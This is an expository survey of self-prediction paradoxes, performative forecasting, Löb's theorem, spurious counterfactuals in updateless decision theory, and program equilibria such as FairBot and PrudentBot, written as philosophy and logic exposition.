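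*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies reflective oracles to a predictor that learns from experience. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s by combining many hypotheses about its source, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Normally the best such predictor is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so it can't be one of them. With a reflective oracle, the predictor is one of its own hypotheses, and so is any source whose probabilities a program can calculate from the predictor's forecasts. For example, a source could output 1 with probability 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is the predictor's forecast of a 1. Since this source is among the hypotheses, the forecasts will approach 0.5.

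Kusum's sources receive the forecasts as approximations, to any accuracy they request. Their reactions can't jump at 0.5, because they can't confirm from an approximation that a forecast is exactly 0.5. Scriven's agent can react with a jump because the predictor tells her an exact number.

### True predictions and good outcomes

A correct forecast can be less useful than an incorrect one. Suppose the program deletes the file with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the probability of deletion that the detector announces. The only correct announcement is 50 per cent, which doesn't indicate which outcome is more likely. If the detector announces 100 per cent, the program deletes the file 90 per cent of the time. One common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with deletion counted as 1 and keeping as 0. By this measure, the average error is 0.25 for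 the correct announcement and 0.10 for the announcement of 100 per cent. Every other announcement also has a smaller average error than the correct one.

Perdomo proves that this can happen even to a forecaster who passes every statistical test in a very wide class. A detector rewarded for accuracy may therefore have an incentive to announce something false. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a forum post, describes a training method that leads to correct announcements instead. The method ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome when adjusting the forecast.

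Agents that learn by trial and error can also reach a fixed point without receiving any prediction. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. The rewards depend partly on a predictor that has access to the learner's policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each action. The paper proves that if the learner keeps trying every action and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, in which every action is the best available when the predictor has predicted that policy.

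In the Death in Damascus example, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the man will be. If the man always chooses the same city, he would do better in the other one, so that policy isn't ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and it is also the best one.

In Newcomb's problem, the ratifiable policy is not the best one. The learner can take the first box or both. In the version Bell and colleagues use, the first box contains 10 if the prediction is that the learner will take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The second always adds 5 to the reward. A learner that always takes only the first box gets 10, and one that always takes both gets 5. But whatever the prediction, taking both brings 5 more than taking only the first, so the learner can settle only on taking both.

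Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists if the rewards and other results of an action change continuously with the policy, but a learner may never settle on it. In Death in Damascus, a learner that picks the city with the higher estimate, except in occasional random trials, never chooses the two cities equally often, so it can't settle. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time. A common type of learner, whose probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates, moves away from that policy when it gets close because of the rewards it receives there.

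## Does a defiant device make a deterministic world unpredictable from inside?

A universe is deterministic if its laws and its complete state at one time fix its state at every later time. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the laws and the position and motion of every particle, and can therefore work out the whole future. Suppose that such a universe contains a box with a red light and a green light, one of which will come on at noon. Anyone who wants to predict which light it will be must press a button of that color at 11:59. The red button turns on the green light, and the green button turns on the red one. Laplace's intelligence should be able to predict the light correctly, but its prediction will be wrong whichever button it presses.

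Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) traces it to two assumptions. The first, "Prediction", is that some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process. The second, "Rebellion", is that some process acts against any prediction it receives. Rebellion is hard to deny because, as Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Newton's laws allow anyone to build a tabletop box that does this. Unlike Scriven's agent, the box is given the prediction, so extra computing power doesn't help the predictor.

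### Two unknowns and three equations

Rummens and Cuypers solve the paradox by comparing an embedded predictor, which is part of the universe, with an imagined external one. Let U₀ be the state of the universe at the start, P the button that the embedded predictor presses, and A the light that comes on. The external predictor makes a prediction P*, which affects nothing in the universe.

| | External predictor | Embedded predictor |
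|---|---|---|
| What the laws fix | P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀) | P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀) |
| What a correct prediction requires | P* = A | P = A |
| Unknowns | P, A and P* | P and A |

Here g and h stand for whatever the laws imply about the button and the light. The external predictor has three equations for three unknowns, so it can work out A and set P* to the same value. The embedded predictor has three equations for only two unknowns. The first two already fix P and A, and the third requires them to be equal, which they may not be. Similarly, x = 2, y = 2 and x = y are consistent, but x = 2, y = 3 and x = y are not.

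Embedded predictions often succeed. An astronomer's computer exerts a slight gravitational pull on Jupiter, but she can ignore it when she predicts the planet's position. Rummens and Cuypers note that she can never remove such effects completely, because gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range. With the box, the effect is too large to ignore. The light (A) is always the opposite of the button (P), so a correct prediction would require P = not-P, which is impossible because negation has no fixed point.

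The predictor's failure is compatible with determinism. Suppose the predictor presses green whenever it can't find a correct answer. Then P is green, A is red, and U₀ fixed both from the start. The equation P = A fails, but it is a condition for the predictor's success, not a law of nature. As Rummens and Cuypers point out against Scriven, the predictor's information does imply the correct answer, red. But the predictor can't press the red button without making that answer false.

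No device could defy the external predictor in this way. P* is by definition the same as what the device does, so to do the opposite of P*, the device would have to do the opposite of what it does.

However, an embedded predictor can also be right about the box if it doesn't reveal its prediction to the box. It can press the green button while storing "red" in its memory. That record is a physical event in the same universe, and it is correct. It would be false only if the box were connected to the memory and lit the opposite color. The box therefore defeats a predictor only when the light depends on the prediction, and being outside the universe is just one way to prevent that dependence.

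The failure also depends on what the buttons mean. Syrakos (2023), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a row of five falling dominoes and a heavy block that can stand in either of two slots. In the first slot, the block props up the last domino, and in the second, it lets the domino fall. The predictor must put the block in the first slot to signal "it will fall" and in the second to signal "it will stand", so both predictions are bound to fail. Swapping the meanings of the slots would make both bound to succeed, although the dominoes and the laws are the same. Swapping the labels on the two buttons would likewise turn the defiant box into an obedient one. This wouldn't work on a person who understood the new labels, because she would respond to what the prediction means.

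### Does the predictor lack information?

Ismael argues that determinism never implied that a perfect predictor could exist inside the universe, because an embedded predictor can't get the information it needs. Under Newton's laws, no list of past events, however long, implies what will happen next, because an object not on the list could always interfere. The predictor also needs to know that the list is complete, which it can never establish by observing more events.

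In special relativity, some of the information needed for the prediction can't arrive in time, because nothing travels faster than light. Light takes about 8 minutes and 20 seconds to reach the Earth from the Sun, so radiation that leaves the Sun at 11:51:20 arrives at about 11:59:40. That is too late for the predictor to detect it before pressing a button, but early enough to affect the box before noon. However short the interval between a prediction and the event, something the predictor couldn't yet detect could still affect the event.

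This is a good reason to doubt that any embedded predictor could be right about everything, but it doesn't explain the failure with the box. Solar radiation is very unlikely to change which light comes on, and even a predictor that knew everything relevant about the wiring would press the wrong button. Ismael's second explanation fits the case better. Any calculation that uses earlier events to work out which light will come on must include the prediction itself, so the predictor would first have to predict what it is going to predict. This is essentially Rummens and Cuypers's account.

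In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst raises further objections to the argument from missing information. If nobody can know that a list of facts is complete, nobody can know that the universe contains no gold cube heavier than 100,000 tonnes. That standard for knowledge seems too strict. The argument may also fail under other laws of physics. Dorst imagines a universe like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which the state of each cell depends on its neighbours a moment earlier. If the grid had clearly marked edges, an inhabitant could travel around it and piece together its complete state at some past time.

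Dorst's main objection is that the predictor could rely on a lucky guess instead of knowledge. Suppose it has collected every fact about the universe at some past time and correctly guesses that nothing is missing. If it also has the right laws and calculates correctly, its prediction should be true. But the box will make the prediction false, so Dorst asks what prevents the guess from being right.

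### Why a correct guess doesn't help

Dorst's answer depends on what laws of nature are. According to Humeanism, laws are patterns in everything that ever happens, including future events, and they don't make anything happen. The predictor's own mistake is one of these events, so the predictor can't have had the right laws when it made the prediction. Dorst compares this to asking someone to name the tune being played on a piano by playing a note on the same piano. The note becomes part of the tune and can make the answer wrong.

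Dorst thinks that if laws instead exist now and govern what happens next, we have no explanation of why the predictor must be wrong about them. He therefore takes the paradox as evidence for Humeanism. He concedes that his solution also requires that there are not yet any facts about the future, which is hard to reconcile with relativity.

Dorst illustrates the mystery with two colleagues. Avi guesses the laws and the complete state of the universe at some past time. Trey, who envies her, plans to calculate what her guess implies a defiant device will do, then feed that prediction to the device, which will make it false. If Trey calculates correctly, Avi's guess must be wrong. Dorst finds it bizarre that Trey's plans could count against a guess about the past, and says that Avi would have reason to talk him out of them.

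But we shouldn't assume that Trey can calculate correctly. If Avi's guess is right, it describes a universe that contains Trey, so its consequences include the result of his calculation. The device does the opposite of whatever result he feeds it, so he can't both get a correct result and feed it to the device. He might run out of time because he has to simulate his own simulation, like the deletion checker that simulated a program containing the checker. Or he might leave himself out and get the right answer for a universe without him. Avi can therefore keep her guess and doubt his calculation. This explanation works whether laws govern events or summarise them, so the paradox gives us no special reason to be Humeans.

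Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that we can resolve the paradox without denying that a perfect predictor could exist. In their example, someone says that he correctly predicts you will have eggs for breakfast, and that you will choose not to because you heard him. The statement contradicts itself, although it mentions neither determinism nor a perfect predictor. The paradox can also arise without determinism if a being receives information from the future and passes it to the device.

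Dorst agrees that the combination is logically impossible but would still like an explanation. He compares it to an unstoppable force meeting an immovable object. That meeting is logically impossible too, but it is more informative to learn that there is no greatest possible force. Similarly, a correct prediction, its delivery to the box and a working box can't all occur together, but which one fails depends on the particular predictor and box. One predictor might run out of time, while another might press green by default.

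A similar debate concerns the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller tries to kill his grandfather before his own parent is conceived. He must fail, but it seems odd that something will always stop him. *Against the Standard Solution to the Grandfather Paradox* reports a near-consensus that such failures can be explained. One argument is that we should not be surprised when the attempt fails, because we have described the case so that it does. *Time Travel and the Limits of Logic* (2026) considers the puzzle unresolved, because the failure is logically necessary but still seems to need a cause.

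Ismael compares the two paradoxes because a perfect prediction would be like a message from the future. But the time traveller has to be stopped by an accident, such as his gun jamming or his slipping on a banana peel, and stopping a thousand time travellers would take a thousand such accidents. With the box, the prediction turns out wrong without any accident, because the predictor presses a button and the wiring works as usual.

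### Is the halting problem the cause?

Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes a different explanation by the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who traces the paradox to Turing's work on undecidability. Gijsbers argues that an external predictor also has to follow some procedure. If a device inside the universe can carry out the same procedure and do the opposite of the result, the external predictor will be wrong too, even if it never reveals its prediction.

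Being outside the universe doesn't by itself make a predictor reliable. A detector gives a false verdict about the defiant program that contains it, and a separate copy of the detector gives the same false verdict wherever it runs. But this argument works only if the device can finish the predictor's procedure before it has to act. Suppose a computer can simulate the universe exactly, and an external predictor simulates it step by step until noon. A device inside that tried to do the same would have to simulate itself, so it wouldn't have a result by noon. The external predictor can take as long as it needs, so its simulation would correctly show what the device does without a result.

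Syrakos also objects that the halting problem is about unlimited time, whereas the paradox is about a fixed time. For example, we could run a perfect simulation of an immortal man for a thousand years without him saying "abibliophobia", and still not know whether he would say it in year 1,001.

The box with two lights involves nothing undecidable, since it has only two possible inputs and anyone can list what it does after each. If the predictor always presses green when stuck, everyone can work out that the red light will come on. So undecidability can't cause every case of the paradox. The halting proof and the box both depend on reversing a prediction, but the halting proof also needs a program that can obtain the prediction for itself.

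According to Takács, Rummens also rejects Gijsbers's argument as an artificial construction with no bearing on human agents. This objection may hold for people, who can't run a complete simulation of themselves, but it is less convincing for programs, since a programmer can easily write one that runs a given detector on its own code.

### Does determinism contradict itself?

Takács goes further and claims that "scientific determinism" is self-contradictory. Takács assumes a physical predictor that is right about every event, then adds a device like the box, which guarantees an event that the predictor gets wrong. The contradiction shows that no such predictor exists. But Takács's definition of scientific determinism includes complete predictability, whereas ordinary determinism is only the claim that earlier states and the laws fix later ones. The box is consistent with ordinary determinism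 because the laws fix both the button and the light.

Takács also argues that no physical agent can predict its own decisions. Suppose Peter has a complete description of his brain and surroundings, and a computer uses it to work out what he will decide. Reading the prediction on a monitor changes his brain. Takács concludes that the prediction is now out of date, and that every revised prediction would also be out of date as soon as Peter read it.

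However, a complete description would already imply that Peter reads the monitor and what he sees there, so adding these facts can't change what follows from it. If reading the prediction makes it out of date, the computer must have calculated what Peter would do if he didn't read it. A change in Peter's brain also needn't change his decision. He might read that he will have tea, still want tea, and have it, in which case the prediction is a fixed point.

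Syrakos gives a better argument for a narrower conclusion. A computer with N bits of memory generally needs all N to record its complete state at some later time, which leaves no memory for predicting anything else, such as the dominoes. The computer therefore can't completely predict itself unless its later state is simple enough to describe in fewer bits. It can still predict one thing it will do, since a yes-or-no prediction takes a single bit.

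### Wolpert's inference devices

In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved a limit on prediction that doesn't depend on computing power, speed or the laws of physics. He starts from a set of possible worlds. In each world, an inference device has a setting, which can represent the question someone has asked it, and an answer. The answer is "yes" in some worlds and "no" in others.

**A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can have, some setting makes the device answer correctly whether it has that value, in every world with that setting.**

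The table shows a device that infers the colour of one lamp but not whether a second lamp is on. The second lamp is on exactly when the device answers "no".

| World | Question | First lamp | Answer | Second lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the first lamp red? | red | yes | off |
| 2 | Is the first lamp red? | green | no | on |
| 3 | Is the first lamp green? | red | no | on |
| 4 | Is the first lamp green? | green | yes | off |

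The device answers correctly about the first lamp in all four worlds. To infer the second lamp's state, it would need a setting that always gives the right answer to "Is the second lamp on?" No setting can do this, because the second lamp is on exactly when the device answers "no". The same answers would all be correct for "Is the second lamp off?", but the definition requires the device to answer both questions correctly.

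The same argument works for any device, since we can always define a quantity that is the opposite of its answer. Every device therefore fails to infer at least one quantity. Ismael gives a similar example, in which someone asks a predictor whether it is about to display "no". The definition of inference doesn't involve time, so the result covers memory and observation as well as prediction.

Wolpert also proved that two devices can't infer each other's answers if every setting of one is possible together with every setting of the other. If they could, we could set the first device to report whether the second will answer "yes", and the second to report whether the first will answer "no". In a world with both settings, the first device's answer would have to match the second's, and the second's would have to be the opposite of the first's, which is impossible. At most one device in such a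 universe can therefore infer the answers of all the others.

The first theorem guarantees only one failure for each device, on a question about its own answer. Another device may easily infer the same quantity. For example, a camera pointed at the second lamp would show whether it was on. The failure matters in practice when something people care about depends on the answer, as the light in the box does.

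### Sealed predictions

A predictor can avoid the paradox by keeping its prediction secret. In one of Takács's examples, someone predicts how Jacob will vote, writes the prediction down and posts it to him, and Jacob reads it only after voting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a machine that seals its predictions of a person in an envelope, which she opens after she has acted. She can check that the machine made the predictions in advance, but she can't change her actions in response.

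This test could provide strong evidence that she is predictable. If she makes twenty choices between two options and the envelopes are right every time, random guessing would have had about a one in a million chance of doing as well. She could still act against any prediction someone showed her. The machine might even predict, in another sealed envelope, how she would react to each one.

Sealing a prediction works only if the prediction doesn't affect her choice in some other way. Scriven's driver inferred a prediction that nobody had told him. If she hears that the machine's owner has bet heavily on one outcome, she may guess what is in the envelope. She could also try to calculate the prediction herself, which again raises the question of who can finish in time.

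### Free will

The box can act against a revealed prediction, so a person's ability to do the same doesn't show that they have free will in any sense that a simple machine lacks. Rummens and Cuypers also deny that freedom requires unpredictability. If someone predicts that you will help your neighbour repair a shed, and you do so because you see no reason not to, the correct prediction hasn't made you less free.

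Rummens and Cuypers describe a more selective ability, which they call "take-it-or-leave-it control". People can accept some predictions about themselves and reject others, for instance when they find out the predictor is trying to manipulate them. Rummens and Cuypers say that a deterministic universe can contain this ability. They suggest it may be an essential part of human freedom, but leave the argument for that to later work.

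In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) also uses the paradox to defend a kind of freedom, the ability to decide against any prediction one is told. In her 2019 paper, she argues that this ability explains the feeling of freedom better than Lloyd's theory about the effort of self-prediction does. She points out that even someone who could quickly simulate her own decision could use the result to decide differently.

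Syrakos would like to show that people have free will that physical laws don't determine, but he says the paradox doesn't support that view. He also says it doesn't help philosophers who think free will and determinism are compatible, because it doesn't show that determinism is any less strict. The defiant box behaves exactly as the laws and its wiring require.

Takács defines a free action as one that no predictor could calculate in advance, even in theory. The paradox doesn't show that any human action meets this condition. A person who defies every prediction she hears might still act exactly as predicted in the sealed envelopes. She would then be unfree if freedom requires that nobody can know her choice in advance, but not if it requires only that she can change her choice when she learns what others expect.

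## What changes when the agent looks for proofs instead of running a simulation?

A detector can also determine what a program does by searching for a proof. In a formal system, a proof is a text in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. A standard formal system is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms about the whole numbers. Its sentences can also describe programs, because one can encode a program's text and each stage of its run as numbers.

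The detector checks every text of up to k symbols, where k is a fixed length we choose. It returns "yes" if one of these texts is a proof that the program will delete a file, and "no proof found" otherwise. It always stops, and it is sound if everything the proof system proves is true. But after "no proof found", the program may or may not delete a file.

This detector can't be run in practice, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 texts of just 100 symbols. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that search for proofs about each other, and determines what these programs do by reasoning about them instead of running them.

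### Acting on a proof

Suppose the four-line program uses this detector and obeys it. It deletes the file if it finds a proof that it will, and otherwise keeps it. Deleting and keeping are both consistent with this rule. A detector that simulated the program would never return an answer.

One might expect the proof search to fail too. A proof that the program deletes the file would have to show that the program finds such a proof, which would have to show the same thing again, and no text of k symbols has room for an endless series. But the search succeeds if k is large enough, because of Löb's theorem:

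**If a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P.**

"Provable" here means provable in the same system, which must include Peano arithmetic. The logician Martin Löb published the theorem in *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). Henkin had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable, and the theorem implies that it is.

Let P be "this program deletes the file", and ignore the limit k for a moment. If P is provable, the program finds a proof and deletes the file, so P is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the program's code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves P, so the program finds a proof and deletes the file.

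The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P". One can construct L by a method similar to the one for quines. Assume that the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true". The system can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, because that is what L means. "L is provable" is also provable, because the system can check the proof of L. Together these show that P is provable.
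2. By the assumption, P is then true. This establishes "if L is provable, then P".
3. That sentence is L, so L now has a proof.
4. The system can check that proof, so it proves "L is provable". With step 2, it proves P.

The argument relies only on the general fact that a successful search leads to deletion, so no search has to be carried out. A simulation has to reproduce the search step by step.

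The proof must also fit within k symbols. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. The proof must include k, but writing a number like 1,000,000 takes only seven digits, so the proof grows much more slowly than k and fits once k is large enough. If k is too small, the search fails and the program keeps the file.

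The result also depends on what the program tries to prove. If it looks for a proof that it will keep the file, and deletes the file if it finds none, the same argument shows that it keeps the file. Filan (2026) discusses this in episode 49 of a podcast with Caspar Oesterheld, who devised the program that stops simulating at random. Filan compares choosing what to prove to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, and says that one should choose the good prophecy.

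### Acting against a proof

Suppose the program searches all proofs of up to k symbols for one that shows it will delete the file. If it finds one, it keeps the file, and otherwise it deletes the file. Any proof it found would therefore have a false conclusion, which is impossible in a sound system. So the search fails and the program deletes the file. "This program deletes the file" is true, but it has no proof of up to k symbols in that system.

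The instruction to keep the file never takes effect, but it still matters because without it, there would be a short proof that the program deletes the file whatever it finds. Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calls such an instruction a diagonal step. He notes that it doesn't necessarily make other agents' predictions wrong. Agents that predict only what they can prove may be unable to make a prediction.

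A longer proof does exist. There are only finitely many texts of up to k symbols, so a complete record of the failed search proves that it failed, and therefore that the program deletes the file. As with simulation, a detector with a higher limit can predict this program, but it can fail to predict a new program that contains it. If the program instead had an oracle that reported whether a proof of any length existed, the system would contain no proof of what the program does. An observer could still work that out by assuming that the system is sound, which the system can't prove about itself.

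### True statements that lead to a bad choice

An agent may have a good reason to keep its own action unprovable. In one version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent has its own code and the code of a program that represents its world. For each action, it looks for a proof of "if the agent takes this action, it gets utility u". It then takes the action with the highest u.

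The trouble is that in logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent isn't going to take an action, every statement about what would happen if it did is true. If the agent can prove that it won't take the action, it can prove all of these statements.

Nesov illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the first box holds either 1,000,000 or nothing, and the second always holds 1,000. The world program fills the boxes by running the agent's code, so the prediction is always right. The truth of a statement about the agent can depend on what the agent actually does:

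| Statement | If the agent takes one box | If the agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| "If it takes one box, it gets 1,000,000" | true | true |
| "If it takes both, it gets 1,000" | true | true |
| "If it takes one box, it gets 0" | false | true |
| "If it takes both, it gets 0" | true | false |

If the agent first proves "if it takes one box, it gets 1,000,000" and "if it takes both boxes, it gets 1,000", it takes one box and gets 1,000,000. But if it first proves the statement about both boxes and "if it takes one box, it gets 0", it takes both boxes and gets 1,000. The statement that one box gets it 0 is true, but only because the agent acts on it by taking both boxes, which makes the "if" part false. Decision theorists call such a statement a spurious counterfactual.

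Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how Löb's theorem can produce one. An agent can take 5 or 10, and it knows the order in which it searches for proofs. Suppose it would come across "if it takes 10, it gets 0" before "if it takes 10, it gets 10", provided both had proofs. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes 5. Then it is provable that the agent doesn't take 10, and so that "if it takes 10, it gets 0".
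2. The agent finds this statement first, compares 5 with 0, and takes 5.
3. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if it is provable that the agent takes 5, then the agent takes 5".
4. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent takes 5. If the system is sound, the agent really does take 5.

Step 2 requires knowing the search order. If the argument worked without it, the same reasoning would prove that the agent takes 10, and the system would contradict itself.

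A forum post, *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, describes an agent that accepts proofs from a separate proof finder after checking that they are valid. A malicious proof finder can use Löb's theorem to construct a valid proof that 5 is the best choice, and the agent will act on it. This could also happen by accident. If the world program performs a long calculation before paying out 10, the ordinary proof that 10 is better becomes longer, but the spurious proof can leave out the calculation. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first.

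### Playing chicken with the universe

The diagonal step blocks these proofs. Vladimir Slepnev's 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses it in an agent with an oracle that reports whether a sentence has a proof:

1. If the system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a number u for which the system proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets u".
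3. Take the action with the highest u.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

In Newcomb's problem, the statements about 1,000,000 and 1,000 follow from the world program alone. If the system also proved "if the agent takes one box, it gets 42", it would prove that the agent doesn't take one box, because the agent can't get both 42 and 1,000,000. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore proves only the correct amount for each action, and the agent takes one box.

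Nesov also gives a finite version that needs no oracle. The agent goes through proofs in order of length. Let L be a length that covers the ordinary proofs of the two useful statements, and let N be the number of steps the search needs to check all proofs of up to L symbols. The agent runs the search for N steps and contradicts any prediction of its own action that it finds. If the system is sound, it finds no such prediction, so the agent can't prove what it will do before it decides.

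To rule out spurious statements as well, the agent must apply the diagonal step over a larger number of steps, M. Suppose that "if it takes one box, it gets 1,000,000" and "if it takes one box, it gets 0" both had proofs of up to L symbols. Joining them would prove that the agent doesn't take one box, in slightly more than 2L symbols (perhaps 2,050 if L is 1,000). M must be large enough for the search to reach this combined proof. The agent would then take one box, making the proof's conclusion false. The proof system is sound, so this can't happen, and the spurious statement has no proof of up to L symbols. The agent finds the useful statements and takes one box.

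The programmer has to know L in advance. A commenter on the post objected that changing N changes the agent's code, which could lengthen proofs about the agent and so increase L. Nesov replied that L doesn't depend on N in this example, since the useful proofs ignore the agent's code. In other cases, the programmer would need a value of L that remains large enough after M has been chosen, and some agents may have no such value.

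Benson-Tilsen finds the diagonal step unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might remove the step if it could edit its code. The step is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. An agent that immediately takes any action it assigns probability 0 might still assign an action an infinitely small probability, which is too small to be useful.

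But for a simple class of proof-searching agents without the diagonal step, Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of search order guarantees the best choice. For every action, the agent must first look for a proof that the action brings the best possible result. This has much the same effect as the diagonal step, because if the agent could prove that it wouldn't take an action, it could also prove that the action brings the best possible result. It would then take that action, unless another looked equally good.

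Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that searches this way, from best result to worst. They point out that the method can fail when used to find the best choice for a different program. Suppose a program can answer High, Medium or Low, for a reward of 3, 2 or 1, but its code always makes it answer Low. It provably never answers Medium, so "if it answers Medium, it gets 3" is provable. If the search checks Medium before High, it will pick Medium as the best answer. This proof can exist because the program answers Low whatever the search finds. An agent choosing for itself would act on such a proof by answering Medium, which would make it false that the agent never answers Medium, so a sound system can't contain such a proof about that agent.

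### Two programs that read each other's code

The diagonal step makes "the agent takes one box" unprovable, but "if the agent takes one box, it gets 1,000,000" is still provable. Nesov suggests that the same distinction could help two agents cooperate, because each can still prove how the other's action depends on its own.

The usual test is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Oesterheld's version, each of two players can either take 1 dollar for herself (defect) or give the other player 3 dollars (cooperate). Defecting leaves a player better off whatever the other does, but both players get 3 dollars if they both cooperate and only 1 if they both defect. Now suppose each player submits a program to choose for her, and each program can read the other's code.

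One simple program cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. But an extra space in one text makes both programs defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a less fragile program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection might seem just as consistent. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft.

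Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true. Peano arithmetic can prove this last implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

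This argument depends on what the programs do, so their source code can differ. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or, within limits, different proof systems. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Oesterheld describes an alternative that doesn't need Löb's theorem. The program looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". If the other program is an exact copy, both halves of this sentence mean the same thing, so the proof is easy.

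FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could gain a dollar by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. To prove this about FairBot, PrudentBot must show that FairBot would fail to find a proof that this defector cooperates. Peano arithmetic alone can't show this, because it can't prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent it would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates. PrudentBot therefore runs this second search in Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

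### What a limited proof search leaves open

With a limit on proof length, FairBot still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues compare FairBot with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots with high enough limits defect against each other, even though CupodBot may look more trusting than FairBot. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with cooperation and defection swapped.

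In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot, for a particular proof system. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code produces CupodBot. The system's axioms treat the two actions alike, so the same exchange turns any proof into a valid proof of equal length. If the two programs have the same limit on proof length, their searches therefore either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect, but FairBot's proof would guarantee that CupodBot cooperates. So both searches fail, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

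Other encounters remain unsettled because it can be hard to prove that a search failed. One program in the paper searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot, it finds no proof and cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot would have to prove, in at most k symbols, that the other program's search through proofs of up to k symbols failed.

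Such a proof doesn't always fit within k symbols. Consider the program that keeps the file if it can prove that it will delete it, and deletes the file if the search fails. The search does fail, but no proof of k symbols or fewer can show that it fails and that the program then deletes the file. The search would find that proof and so would not fail. For FairBot, whether such a proof fits is tied to an open question, which is whether the system can prove in about n symbols that it has no contradiction of up to n symbols.

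A computer has checked these results using about 159,000 lines of code in the proof language Lean, most of it written by AI models. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that know only which opponents they might face and how likely each one is. If both players can replace their programs with ones that look the same to the opponent but act differently, the stable outcomes in which each player submits a single program are the same as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect. In their experiments, cooperation generally increased as the programs received more information about each other.

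### Simulations that stop at random

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls FairBot's cooperation a proof of concept. A program can simulate its opponent without understanding it, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) introduced the program that cooperates at once with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running another. Each program further out copies that move, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

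This program still cooperates with probability ε against a program that always defects. A smaller ε reduces that loss but makes the simulations longer. If ε is 1 per cent, two copies need 99 nested simulations on average.

With three players, it can also be hard to tell whom to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the second and third players can each give everyone 3 or keep 8 for themselves, and the first player can punish either of them by taking 3 and giving it to the other. Suppose the first player's program randomly picks the second player's program to simulate and sees it defect. The second player's program may have defected first, or it may have simulated the third player's program, seen it defect, and defected to punish it. Programs that share a list of random numbers can avoid this problem, because they can reconstruct the whole history of simulated moves. Cooper and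 colleagues found a way to handle this game without shared random numbers, but they proved that, without them, simulation can't produce every stable outcome that comparing the programs' texts can.

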